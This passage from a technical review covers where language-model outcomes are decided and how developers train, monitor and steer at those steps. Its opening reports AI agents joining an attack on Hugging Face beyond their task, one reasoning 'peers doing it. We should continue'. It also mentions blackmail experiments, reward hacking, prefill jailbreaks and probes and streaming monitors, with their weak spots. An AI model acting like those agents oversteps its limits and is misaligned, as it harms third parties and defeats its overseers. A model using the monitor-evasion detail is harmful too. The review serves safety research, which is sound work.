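An agent's participation may also have been decided before it joined. Since over 90% of the agents on the board joined once there was a working exploit, many probably had a high chance of joining as soon as an opportunity arose. Starting to look for cheats, or discovering the board, may have mattered more than the moment of joining. METR's data can't settle this, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and nearly all of METR's transcripts come from those that used the board. METR also had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so it couldn't resample their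 runs.

The agents' stated reasons are weak evidence too. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 21 in helping other agents, but METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The blackmail experiment also suggests that a model's written reasons may have little effect on what it does. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.

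### Comparing the behaviours

The studies used different measures, so the comparison below is approximate. It includes refusal and ordinary reasoning problems for reference.

| Behaviour | Concentrated in few steps? | Early? | Position known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by chat models | Forced openings have large effects, but the prompt settles most clearly harmful requests | Yes | Mostly, at the opening words |
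| Answers to reasoning problems | Sharp changes in some runs | Varies widely | Poorly |
| Blackmail | Possibly, at sentences that form a plan | Results are by content, not position | No |
| Following an unmentioned hint | Effect of the written reasoning is gradual | Not measured with the hint in place | No |
| Biased hiring decisions | Spread over many kinds of sentence | Not measured | No |
| Advice to deceive | Forced answers switch back and forth | Later than honest advice | No |
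| Implanted misaligned reasoning | Triggers in the prompt largely settle it | Before the reasoning starts | Yes, by design |
| Failure of agents at tasks | Sharp drop in 17 of 47 coding runs | From the first third to late in the run | Poorly |
| Joining the Hugging Face attack | Joining was, within a few hours | Different points in different runs | Only through an outside event |

Apart from the implanted triggers, refusal is the only behaviour here whose likely position an observer could predict before the run, and only if the model answers without deliberating first. An observer could know to look for a plan to use the affair in the blackmail case, or a working exploit on the message board in the Hugging Face attack, without knowing when it would appear. The hinted answers are harder because the reasoning can reach the wrong answer through many small choices that each look ordinary.

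## Training experiments that treat some steps differently from others

If a few steps largely settle an outcome, developers could train a model mainly on those steps, or let training change its behavior more or less there than at other steps. Researchers have tried this for mathematics, programming, safety and image generation. Most methods for language models start from one standard objective and change how much each token counts.

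### The standard objective and its weighted form

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response y a reward R(y), and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the new model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The quantity to maximise is

E[R(y)] − β · Σ_t E[KL_t]

Here KL_t is the KL divergence of the new model's prediction for token t from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum gives every token the same weight. It also equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

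In its simplest form, an update follows the gradient of a sum over the tokens of the sampled responses. With a separate weight for each position, this sum is

Σ_t [ w_t · A · log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − β_t · KL_t ]

where x is the prompt and π is the model in training. A is the response's *advantage*, which measures how much better it scored than other responses to the same prompt. Standard training sets every w_t to 1 and every β_t to β.

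Most of the studies below use GRPO or a variant of it. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and a program checks the final answers. The advantage of a solution is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that in a derivation of 3,000 tokens, "Let" and "=" get as much credit as the step that decides the argument.

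Giving every token equal credit does less harm than this suggests. A token that has no effect on the outcome appears in both good and bad solutions, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out on average, though they add noise.

Nor does an even penalty spread the changes evenly. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best possible model has an exact formula. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by

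(1 + c · p_t) / (1 + c · p_{t−1}), where c = e^(1/β) − 1

and p_{t−1} and p_t are the reference model's chances of a right answer before and after the token. A token that leaves this chance unchanged keeps its old probability. Take the earlier example of a step that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.9 in a fifth of runs and lowers it to 0.025 in the rest. With β = 0.5, ideal training would raise the probability of the good choice at that step from 20% to 59%.

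The standard objective therefore already concentrates change at decision points, if training reaches the optimum. Weighting steps unevenly can still help because real training is noisy and stops early, or because the reward leaves out something the developer wants to protect.

### Training on single decisive tokens

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* finds decisive tokens by resampling and trains on those alone, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO usually compares complete responses, but the Phi-4 team objects to this because a correct solution can contain bad choices. In the GPT-4o solution described earlier, one token lowered the chance of success. Ordinary DPO would have pushed the model strongly towards that token, because the solution was correct and the token had a probability of only 0.12.

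Instead, the team used the question and the solution so far as the prompt, and a single token as each response. Each pair has an accepted token, which raises the chance of success, and a rejected token, which lowers it. In one pair, from a physics question, the solution so far ends with "Given", the accepted token is "the", and the rejected token is "that". Decisive tokens are often not mistakes. In another example, two ways of clearing fractions from an equation are equally valid, but the model succeeds more often with one of them.

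The training set had about 250,000 pairs, over half of them from multiple-choice questions. A second round of DPO used about 850,000 pairs of complete responses, which GPT-4o had compared. The team tested each round alone and both together:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Single-token pairs only | Complete responses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
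| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| ArenaHard (a GPT-4 model as judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Single-token training accounts for nearly all of the gain on MATH, but the two rounds also used different questions and different ways of deciding which response was better. To isolate the benefit of targeting one token, the team would have had to train on complete right and wrong solutions to the same questions.

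### Training on high-entropy tokens

Measuring entropy takes much less compute than resampling, though entropy is a weak sign of decisions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used it to choose which tokens to train on. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty. In each batch, they set w_t to 1 for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and to 0 for the others.

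In a sample of over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and the top fifth were above 0.672, which is close to the 0.693 of an even choice between two tokens. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" tended to have high entropy, while word endings and pieces of formulas had low entropy.

The method helped the two larger models most. The table also includes two later studies. Scores are averages over several benchmarks and are comparable only within a row.

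| Model and task | All tokens | High-entropy 20% | Random 20% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | 66.6 | 70.7 | – | Wang, Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 61.4 | 64.4 | – | Wang, Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 53.7 | 54.2 | – | Wang, Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 34.4 | 34.4 | 33.7 | Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* |
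| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questions about images | 57.1 | 56.5 | slightly lower | Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough* |

The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question competition, where the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%, or about three more correct answers per attempt. The model also improved on programming problems, although it had trained only on mathematics. Training on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

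Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all the gains from this kind of training. Part of this result follows from the gradient, which is close to zero for tokens the model was almost certain to write. Masking the half of tokens with an entropy below 0.01 therefore barely changes the update. The mask mainly affects the roughly 30% of tokens with an entropy between 0.01 and 0.672, and the rare improbable tokens that the model samples at low-entropy positions.

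Responses also became longer, by 24% for the largest model and 61% for the mid-sized one, so part of the gain may come from more reasoning rather than better choices at forks.

The uncertain positions stayed mostly the same during training. On the same texts, 87% of the positions in the top fifth for uncertainty in the trained 14-billion-parameter model were also in the top fifth in its base model. So training seems to have changed what the model does at uncertain positions more than which positions are uncertain.

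### Replications and refinements

The natural control is to train on a random fifth of the tokens, which discards as much training signal but doesn't use entropy to choose the tokens. In one experiment by Li, Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B reached 42.6% accuracy when trained on a random fifth and 43.6% when trained on all tokens. They describe this as recovering 97.8% of the full score, but the share of the *improvement* would be lower because the model already gets some questions right before this training.

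Training on a random fifth of the tokens is expected to work, because on average it gives the same update as training on all of them, only with more noise, and over many updates it covers every kind of token. A few tokens could therefore still matter much more than the rest. But because a random fifth works, a method for picking tokens has to beat a random choice before its success is evidence about where outcomes are decided.

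In a second comparison with repeated runs, training on the highest-entropy fifth of tokens averaged 34.35, training on all tokens 34.39, and training on a random fifth 33.70. Scores varied between runs by about 0.5 to 1.1 points. High-entropy training did better on MATH (74.4% against 71.8%) but worse on the much harder AIME (1.8% against 5.8%). The nearly equal averages for high-entropy and all-token training match the original study, which also found almost no gain for a model of this size. The AIME result conflicts with a replication by Jin and colleagues, in which training on the top 10% or 20% of tokens did better on the 2024 AIME than training on all tokens or a random selection.

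Li, Wu and colleagues also trained on only the first or the last fifth of each response. With the first fifth, the model learned almost nothing and its responses shrank. Training on the last fifth worked better but still fell far short of training on the whole response. These results are evidence against concentrating on early tokens when training a model to reason, but weaker evidence about where answers are decided, because the collapse in response length may only reflect unstable training.

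In another experiment, they trained only on tokens for which the model had spread its attention widely over the earlier text. Five of eight runs collapsed, but the other three reached 12.3% on AIME, about twice the score of training on all tokens, so a single run could have been misleading. Keeping every token and gradually changing how much weight each one got worked better than any mask. When they started with more weight on tokens with narrow attention and later shifted it to those with wide attention, the average rose from 34.4 to 37.4.

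For questions about images, Jin and colleagues report that entropy-based selection "collapses", because words that depend on the picture often have low entropy. If the picture shows a triangle with a right angle, for example, the model may write "right" with near certainty. The drop they measured was milder than "collapses" suggests, since training on the high-entropy fifth of tokens still achieved 92% of the gain from full training over the untrained model's score of 50.1. That fifth also contained 59% of the tokens most sensitive to noise in the image, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Choosing tokens by both entropy and dependence on the image raised the score to 58.8.

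Other refinements replace or adjust the entropy measure. Entropy can be high even when one token is the clear favourite. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and 300 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is 2.3, more than three times that of an even choice between two tokens. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* therefore uses the gap between the two most probable tokens. Tokens score lowest when the gap is 0.9 or more and highest when it is 0.3 or less, and the method shifts credit towards high-scoring tokens while keeping the average unchanged. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) considers how surprising the chosen token was, given the entropy at that position. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) selects tokens by how much their probability distributions diverge, and reports substantial gains from updating only the top 10%.

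All these measures use only the model's predictions, not the outcome, so they can still favour steps where the model is only choosing between harmless synonyms. Pivotal token search avoids this by measuring the chance of success directly, but it takes much more compute.

### Looser limits for learning new skills

Besides the KL penalty, GRPO uses *clipping*, which limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. A typical rule stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the model wrote the response. This rule is much stricter for improbable tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the limit, which would be 1.08, while one at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. *DLER* (2025) found that many of the clipped tokens were improbable, high-entropy words that start a new step of reasoning. Raising the upper limit kept more of them in training.

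In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) varied the KL penalty across tokens. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to N digits and write out its working. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on longer numbers. The model tended to fail at the tokens where it had to process the extra digits, because it treated the number as shorter than it was. An error at one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer.

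Despite the title, the method keeps the penalty but multiplies it at each token by a power of the old model's certainty:

β_t = β · [(H_max − H_t) / H_max]^b

H_t is the old model's entropy at that token, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and b is a setting. With b = 10, a token with a certainty of 0.99 keeps 90% of its penalty, while one with a certainty of 0.7 keeps less than 3%. The uneven penalty worked much better than the standard one for models trained on up to seven digits and then fine-tuned on eight. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at the critical tokens often fell back to its starting level.

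The method works only if the old model is uncertain where it needs to change. At the critical tokens, average certainty was 0.33 lower than elsewhere for models trained on up to three digits, but only 0.13 lower for those trained on up to seven. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't deal with overconfidence. A model that is confidently wrong would face the full penalty for changing the tokens it gets wrong.

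Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to models with up to 30 billion parameters. Their method, Archer, trains on all tokens but sorts them into two groups by entropy. High-entropy tokens get a smaller KL weight and a wider clipping range, so the model can explore other lines of reasoning. Low-entropy tokens get stricter limits, meant to preserve facts and basic skills. Archer sets a separate entropy threshold for each response, because a single threshold for the whole batch could label as few as 4% of the tokens in a confident response as high-entropy.

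Liu and colleagues report that their method gave better results in mathematics and programming than either uniform limits or the 80/20 mask. In their tests, masking low-entropy tokens lowered performance, and removing the KL penalty made training collapse. Wang, Yu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and saw no collapse. The starting models may explain the difference, since Wang, Yu and colleagues used base models. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the penalty matters more for models that have already been extensively fine-tuned.

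*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also applies its KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, but for a different reason. The penalty is meant to keep the model from becoming so certain at those positions that it stops exploring.

### Tighter limits to protect refusals

Safety researchers have used uneven limits in the opposite way. Further training can remove a model's refusals, even when the new data have nothing to do with safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues, whose study introduced the idea of shallow safety alignment, therefore proposed a fine-tuning objective that protects the first few tokens of a response. For each training example, it minimises

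−Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_aligned(y_t | x, y_<t)] )

where π_aligned is the safe model before fine-tuning and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones.

The gradient for each token is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by 2/(1 + r^β_t), where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one. At the start r is 1 and the factor is 1, so training begins as usual. Once a token has become ten times as probable, the factor is about 0.02 at the second to fifth positions but 0.89 at later ones, so the model can learn new content while its opening words stay close to those of the safe model.

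In one test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful questions and answers. The model gave harmful answers to about 89% of test requests after ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% after fine-tuning with the constraint. On harmless data sets, constrained fine-tuning taught the model most of what ordinary fine-tuning did. The constraint only protects a model when the developer controls the training objective, as when customers fine-tune it through a company's own service. Someone who has downloaded the model can leave the constraint out.

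So capability researchers loosen the limits at likely decision points, while safety researchers tighten them. Both can be right, because a penalty for departing from the reference model preserves whatever that model already does. In mathematics training, the reference model often chooses badly, and a program can check whether a change helped. When a customer fine-tunes a safe model, the reference model already refuses as it should, and the new data may be harmful or ignore safety. In either case, a small change at a decision point can greatly improve or worsen the outcome.

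When a developer trains an already safe model for new skills, an entropy-based rule like Archer's can conflict with keeping the model safe. The rule would keep strict limits on the opening of a reply to a clearly harmful request, because the model is almost certain to refuse. If the request is borderline, the opening may be uncertain, and the rule would loosen the limits where refusal is still undecided. Entropy alone can't distinguish a choice between two proof strategies from a choice between refusing and complying.

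A constraint on fixed positions, such as the first five tokens, would protect the wrong words in a model that reasons before it answers, because those tokens belong to the reasoning rather than the answer.

### Making safety training reach further into a response

Qi and colleagues' other remedy changes the training data instead of the weights. They trained the model to write a refusal after a harmful request and the first k tokens of a harmful answer. In half the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless examples to keep the model useful.

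These *recovery examples* produce a strong learning signal deep in the response, because "I cannot" is very hard to predict after forty tokens of harmful instructions. The later tokens of an ordinary refusal add little to training because the opening makes them easy to predict. When an attacker forced the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat responded harmfully about 42% of the time before this training and about 3% after it.

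*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* strengthened the later tokens without position weights or recovery examples. It used DPO with complete safe and unsafe answers, sorted the pairs from easy to hard, and split the training into three stages. The model from each stage became the reference model for the next. The starting models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Yi with their safety training removed.

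The study measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less probable training makes each token of an unsafe answer. Ordinary DPO typically made tokens 20 to 100 about 27 times less probable than before training (the earlier figure of 3.3), and the staged method typically made them about 8,000 times less probable (the earlier figure of 9.0). When attackers forced a harmful opening, their average success rate across the three models fell from 45% to 23%.

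Suppression grew at nearly every position, although the paper presents the result as deeper alignment. Total suppression was about three times as large as with ordinary DPO over the whole response and 2.7 times as large over tokens 20 to 100, so the later tokens account for about the same share of the effect as with ordinary DPO. One likely reason for the overall growth is that the DPO penalty applies only to changes from the latest reference model, so a model can move further from its starting point over three stages than over one.

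*ShallowDefend* keeps the effect of safety training concentrated but moves it from the opening words of the reply to the assessment and decision that precede the reply. The decision is a line that reads COMPLY or REFUSE. In one version, the reward depends on whether this line matches the known nature of the conversation, so training needs no judge. The format puts the decision in a known place, so the developer doesn't have to find it.

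The tests used harmful requests spread over several messages:

| Model | Safe replies before | Safe replies after | Harmless prompts refused before | Harmless prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 90.4% | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 93.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |

In *ShallowDefend*, refusals of harmless prompts doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other, though the paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest. These prompts come from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so refusals would probably increase less in everyday use.

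The decision line seems to matter more than the assessment. Removing the line but keeping the assessment reduced safety on every test set, and against human-written attacks the model became less safe than the undefended model. Training also worked when the learning signal covered only the text up to the decision, though the model then refused unnecessarily somewhat more often.

The team also replaced the assessment and decision with its own text. When it inserted REFUSE, even untrained models always replied safely. When it inserted COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe, but the trained ones still replied mostly safely. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decision, and the trained models' safety doesn't depend on this one token. That safety can still weaken later in the response. When the team forced REFUSE and then inserted the opening of a harmful answer,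 Qwen3's protection faded almost as fast as before training, while Llama's lasted longer.

### Training image generators on selected steps

Reinforcement learning for image generators usually rewards the finished picture. Many current models draw noise only once, at the start, so the training program has to add fresh noise at later steps to get different pictures from the same starting point. The program can add this noise at all of the later steps or only at some of them.

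*MixGRPO* (2025) adds noise to a short window of neighbouring steps and trains only on those. The window starts at the noisiest steps and moves later as training goes on. Compared with DanceGRPO, an earlier method, it cut training time by nearly half and scored higher on automatic measures of human preference. A faster variant cut training time by 71%.

*TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) adds noise at a single step and keeps the rest of the run deterministic, so any difference in reward between the resulting pictures must come from that step. It also gives more weight to the early, noisier steps, where added noise can change the picture most.

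This comparison measures how much disturbing a step changes the outcome, not how much of the ordinary variation in outcomes comes from that step. Like the single-step tests of guidance, it can also miss effects that build up over neighbouring steps.

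## Monitoring and steering experiments, and where checks do most good

Besides training a model differently at decisive steps, a developer can check its output while it runs and stop or redirect it if a check raises an alarm. Checks that need little time or compute can run at every step. Careful review by a large model or a person takes too much time or compute to do at every step, so the developer has to choose which steps to review.

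### Predicting unsafe responses from the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested how early a monitor can tell whether a reasoning model will comply with a harmful request. They used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (three from the s1.1 series and two smaller DeepSeek-R1 distillations). Training on mathematics and science had weakened these models' refusals. The harmful requests came from StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. The researchers cut the reasoning after each sentence, made the model respond from there, and had an automatic grader label the response safe or unsafe. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activations at the end of the sentence.

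With s1.1-7B on StrongReject, the probe reached an F1 score of 69.1, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano, which read the text of the reasoning. F1 combines precision (the share of the monitor's positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds). A "positive" here is a *safe* response, and about 27% of the responses were safe. A monitor that called every response safe would score about 43, only somewhat below GPT-4.1-nano.

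The probe had the highest F1 for all five models on StrongReject, and for s1.1-7B on all three benchmarks. Its lead is less clear on the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. For the Llama-based model, a text classifier scored 61.1 on this measure and the probe scored 54.2.

Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a test of 60 examples. Those who had first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had learned to rely on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. The text can also mislead. In one case, s1.1 wrote that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave the instructions anyway.

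Chan and colleagues report that after 20 sentences of reasoning, a probe can predict whether a response up to 50 sentences later will be safe. They describe a similar pattern in other model families and sizes. For s1.1-7B on StrongReject, accuracy was modest. Probes trained for the task had an F1 of about 50 to 60 at that distance after 30 to 40 sentences of reasoning. After five sentences or fewer, F1 was 35 to 40, probably no better than calling everything safe. Probes trained only on complete reasoning did better, which the researchers take as a sign that a model's early stance usually persists.

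With those probes, F1 rose in a roughly straight line from 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Much of the signal was therefore available from the prompt, which is consistent with the probe recognising the kinds of request the model tends to answer. The line is an average, so it could hide a sharp change at a different point in each run. The later readings may also partly reflect words the model is about to write, the problem Han and colleagues found in other probes.

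### Repeating the model's own safety check

A model's safety assessment is clearest at the special tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, and *Any-Depth Alignment* uses this for a check that can run at any point in a response. Every 25 to 100 tokens, a program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds these special tokens to it. In one version, the model writes up to 20 more tokens in the copy, and the program stops the response if they contain a refusal. In the other, the program runs a linear probe on the activations at the added tokens. If the check raises no alarm, the program discards the copy and the response continues.

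The test made Gemma-2-9B continue from the first 500 tokens of harmful answers. On four sets of requests, the unprotected model refused at most 1.3% of the time, and a version trained on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples refused 47–61% of the time. The first version of the check led to refusals in 79–94% of cases, and the probe stopped at least 99.7% of cases. The probe wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of responses on each of eight harmless test sets.

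Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the response is, because it reuses computation the model has already done. A separate safety model takes nearly half a second to read a 10,000-token response.

The harmful answers were openly harmful and came from another model that the researchers had trained to misbehave. The result therefore shows that the check can recognise existing harmful text, not that it can predict such text. The study also found that harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart right after the prompt but easier as the response went on. This comparison used a two-dimensional summary of the activations, so a probe on the full activations might do better at the start.

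### Checking text as it streams

Chatbots usually show text as they generate it, so a check on the finished response comes too late to keep harmful text from the reader. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor that scores each token as it appears. It stopped harmful responses after an average of 18% of their tokens and was about as accurate as detectors that read the whole response.

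This early stopping doesn't show that the outcomes were decided early. In the study's data, harmful words made up about a third of a typical harmful response and were spread roughly evenly through the responses, so some would usually appear near the start.

The prompt was also a strong clue to whether a response was harmful. In the data, 99% of harmful responses followed a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of harmless ones. A detector that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would have an average F1 of about 78. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter detector, trained on complete responses but applied to partial ones, scored 78.6 with almost the same pattern of errors, so it may have done little more than detect harmful prompts. The streaming monitor of the same size scored 97.5, so it must have used the responses too.

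Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used resampling in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* to teach a monitor where unsafe text begins. They cut each unsafe training response after every token and had several language models continue it. They marked the unsafe part as starting at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe. The first condition resembles a threshold on the outcome probability, although the continuations came from other models. The second was necessary because continuations were often unsafe even when the text so far was harmless. The monitor therefore learns not to flag a response when an unsafe outcome is likely but nothing unsafe has appeared yet.

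On average, this monitor's F1 was about two points lower than that of a version that reads complete responses. In 86% of 813 test responses, its first alarm fell in the first sentence that human annotators had marked unsafe. The monitor found the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of responses that included reasoning. The researchers dropped responses on which annotators disagreed, so these rates may be lower in practice.

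*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores Claude's activations during every exchange. If the score is high enough, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this two-stage design to a 2001 object-detection system that rejected most candidates with a first test that needed little compute.

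The probe is also trained to detect harm rather than predict it. Suppose two equally common conversations share a harmless opening, but only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% during the opening, which is the correct forecast. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the training so that scoring the opening as harmless carries no penalty. A single alarm blocks the rest of a response, so they want the probe to respond to harmful content and not to the possibility of it.

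They ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. This figure includes correct alarms, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. The system used 3.5% as much compute as their version of the previous system. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the original system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. If the two older systems use about the same amount of compute, the new one adds less than 1%.

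Testers paid to break the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, they would be expected to find three or four, so part of the improvement could be luck.

More frequent checks create more chances for a false alarm. Evaluations such as *NExT-Guard* (2026) count a response as unsafe if a streaming monitor triggers at any point. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 100 checks will flag 9.5% of harmless responses. All three streaming monitors therefore require more than one suspicious token. Zhao and colleagues require two in a row, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, and Li, Sheng and colleagues wait for a set number of suspicious tokens. Raising this number from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from 0.99 to 0.91. It also lets more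 harmful text through before the monitor acts.

### Steering after an alarm

A monitor can also redirect a response instead of ending it. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used a safety model to score each reasoning step. When a step scored too low, their program rejected it, inserted the words "Wait, think safely" and sampled a new step. Across five models that process images and text, this cut the average success rate of attacks from 44.0% to 5.3%. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test stayed at 63.5%, and each answer took 0.1 to 0.6 seconds longer.

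To see how many steps needed steering, the researchers steered only the first few. In each of three pairings of a model with a set of attacks, steering one to three steps was enough to bring the attack success rate close to its lowest level. This shows that early steering can be enough, but not that it works better than late steering, because they never tried steering only the later steps. Their measure also favours early steering. It counts an attack as successful if the reasoning contains harmful content, even if the final answer is safe, and a late correction can't remove what the model has already written.

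Steering only at the very start is not enough. A method that always begins the reasoning with a safety phrase left the average attack success rate at 31.8%. Without the inserted words, sampling up to 20 candidates for a step also failed to produce one that scored as safe. For these prompts, unsafe reasoning was close to certain in ordinary runs, yet a small forced change could still redirect it. In the blackmail experiments, by contrast, inserted sentences had much less effect than sentences the model wrote itself. This difference may be because Ghosal and colleagues checked the model's next step and could intervene again. They also chose the phrase using examples from the benchmarks on which they tested it, which may have helped.

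Zhao and colleagues combined their streaming monitor with CARE, which holds back the latest 40 tokens. After an alarm, the program deletes the unsafe text and has the model try again, up to five times. For Qwen3-4B answering without reasoning, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited an average of 70 extra tokens. With reasoning, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, and the average wait was 101 tokens. A second automatic judge gave higher rates both before and after CARE was applied (afterward, 95.7% without reasoning and 88.9% with it), so it is uncertain how many responses are still unsafe.

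### Ten checks for a hundred steps

Suppose a run has 100 steps and a developer can run at most 10 careful checks. A check at a given step has a 0.8 chance of catching a bad decision made there and no chance of catching one made elsewhere. Suppose also that 70% of bad decisions are spread evenly over the first 10 steps and the other 30% evenly over the remaining 90.

Checking all of the first 10 steps catches 0.8 × 70% = 56% of the bad decisions. Checking every tenth step covers a tenth of both the early and later steps, so it catches only 0.8 × 10% = 8%.

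The early plan does better whenever more than 10% of bad decisions fall in the first 10 steps, so even knowing roughly where they fall is useful. But this knowledge has to stay correct, because if all bad decisions move past step 10, the early plan catches none of them. The evenly spaced plan still catches 8%, as long as the new positions are unrelated to its schedule.

The result changes if a decision leaves lasting evidence, such as a false entry in a file. A single check at the end then catches 80% of bad decisions, wherever they fell, but only after any harm is done. If the evidence lasts for 10 steps, checking every tenth step also catches 80%, with an average delay of 4.5 steps. The same schedule catches only 8% if the evidence lasts only for the step itself. It can therefore be more useful to know how long evidence lasts than where decisions fall.

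A lightweight monitor run at every step can also help choose which steps to check carefully. Suppose it flags the 10 most suspicious steps in each run, and the bad decision is among them 90% of the time. If careful checks catch 80% of the bad decisions they examine, checking those 10 steps would catch 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all bad decisions, without any assumption about when they occur. The two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++ works similarly, although it selects exchanges rather than steps.

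These figures exclude false alarms. If a careful check wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, 10 checks will interrupt nearly 10% of harmless runs, and 100 checks will interrupt 63%.

### Preventing harm and detecting it

To prevent harm, a check has to come after the decision but early enough to stop its consequences. In a streamed response, harmful text can follow the decision within a few tokens, so the check must come soon after the decision unless the program holds text back, as CARE does. A check meant to discover misbehaviour afterwards can wait until the evidence is clearest, which may be long after the decision.

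Agents often do harm through a specific action, such as deleting files. A check just before the action can prevent the harm, whether the agent decided to act one step earlier or eighty. The point just before an irreversible action is therefore a good place for a check, even when nobody knows where in the trajectory the agent makes its decision.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that works this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks tool calls for destructive actions before they run. According to Backslash Security, reading files and editing those within the project don't trigger the classifier, while shell commands, web requests and anything outside the project do. A quick first stage clears most actions, and a second stage reasons about those the first flags. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*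 reports that after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, the system goes back to asking a person for approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users who have to approve every action eventually stop paying close attention. The 0.8 in the worked example would then fall as the number of checks rose. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who reserves manual checks for sensitive work. He leaves auto mode and verifies each tool call himself when a session can change live infrastructure.

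A check on an action works only if the action itself looks harmful. In the hiring experiment, each rejection looked ordinary, and the bias appeared only across many candidates. A check before each decision would miss that kind of harm, so detecting it requires comparing records from many runs.

Checks are also hard to place at a fixed distance before a risky action. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) tracked activations linked to reward hacking (gaming how a task is scored). The timing of these activations varied, and they did not always rise before risky actions. Developers of image models can apply guidance over a fixed range of noise levels, but the agent studies found no comparable range.

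There is little direct evidence on how to distribute checks over an agent's run. *AgentSoV* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, notes that developers generally put checks at fixed places or at every relevant step. It found no dedicated benchmark for placing a limited number of monitors in such systems. The case for any allocation therefore still depends largely on arithmetic like the example above.

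### When decisions move away from the checks
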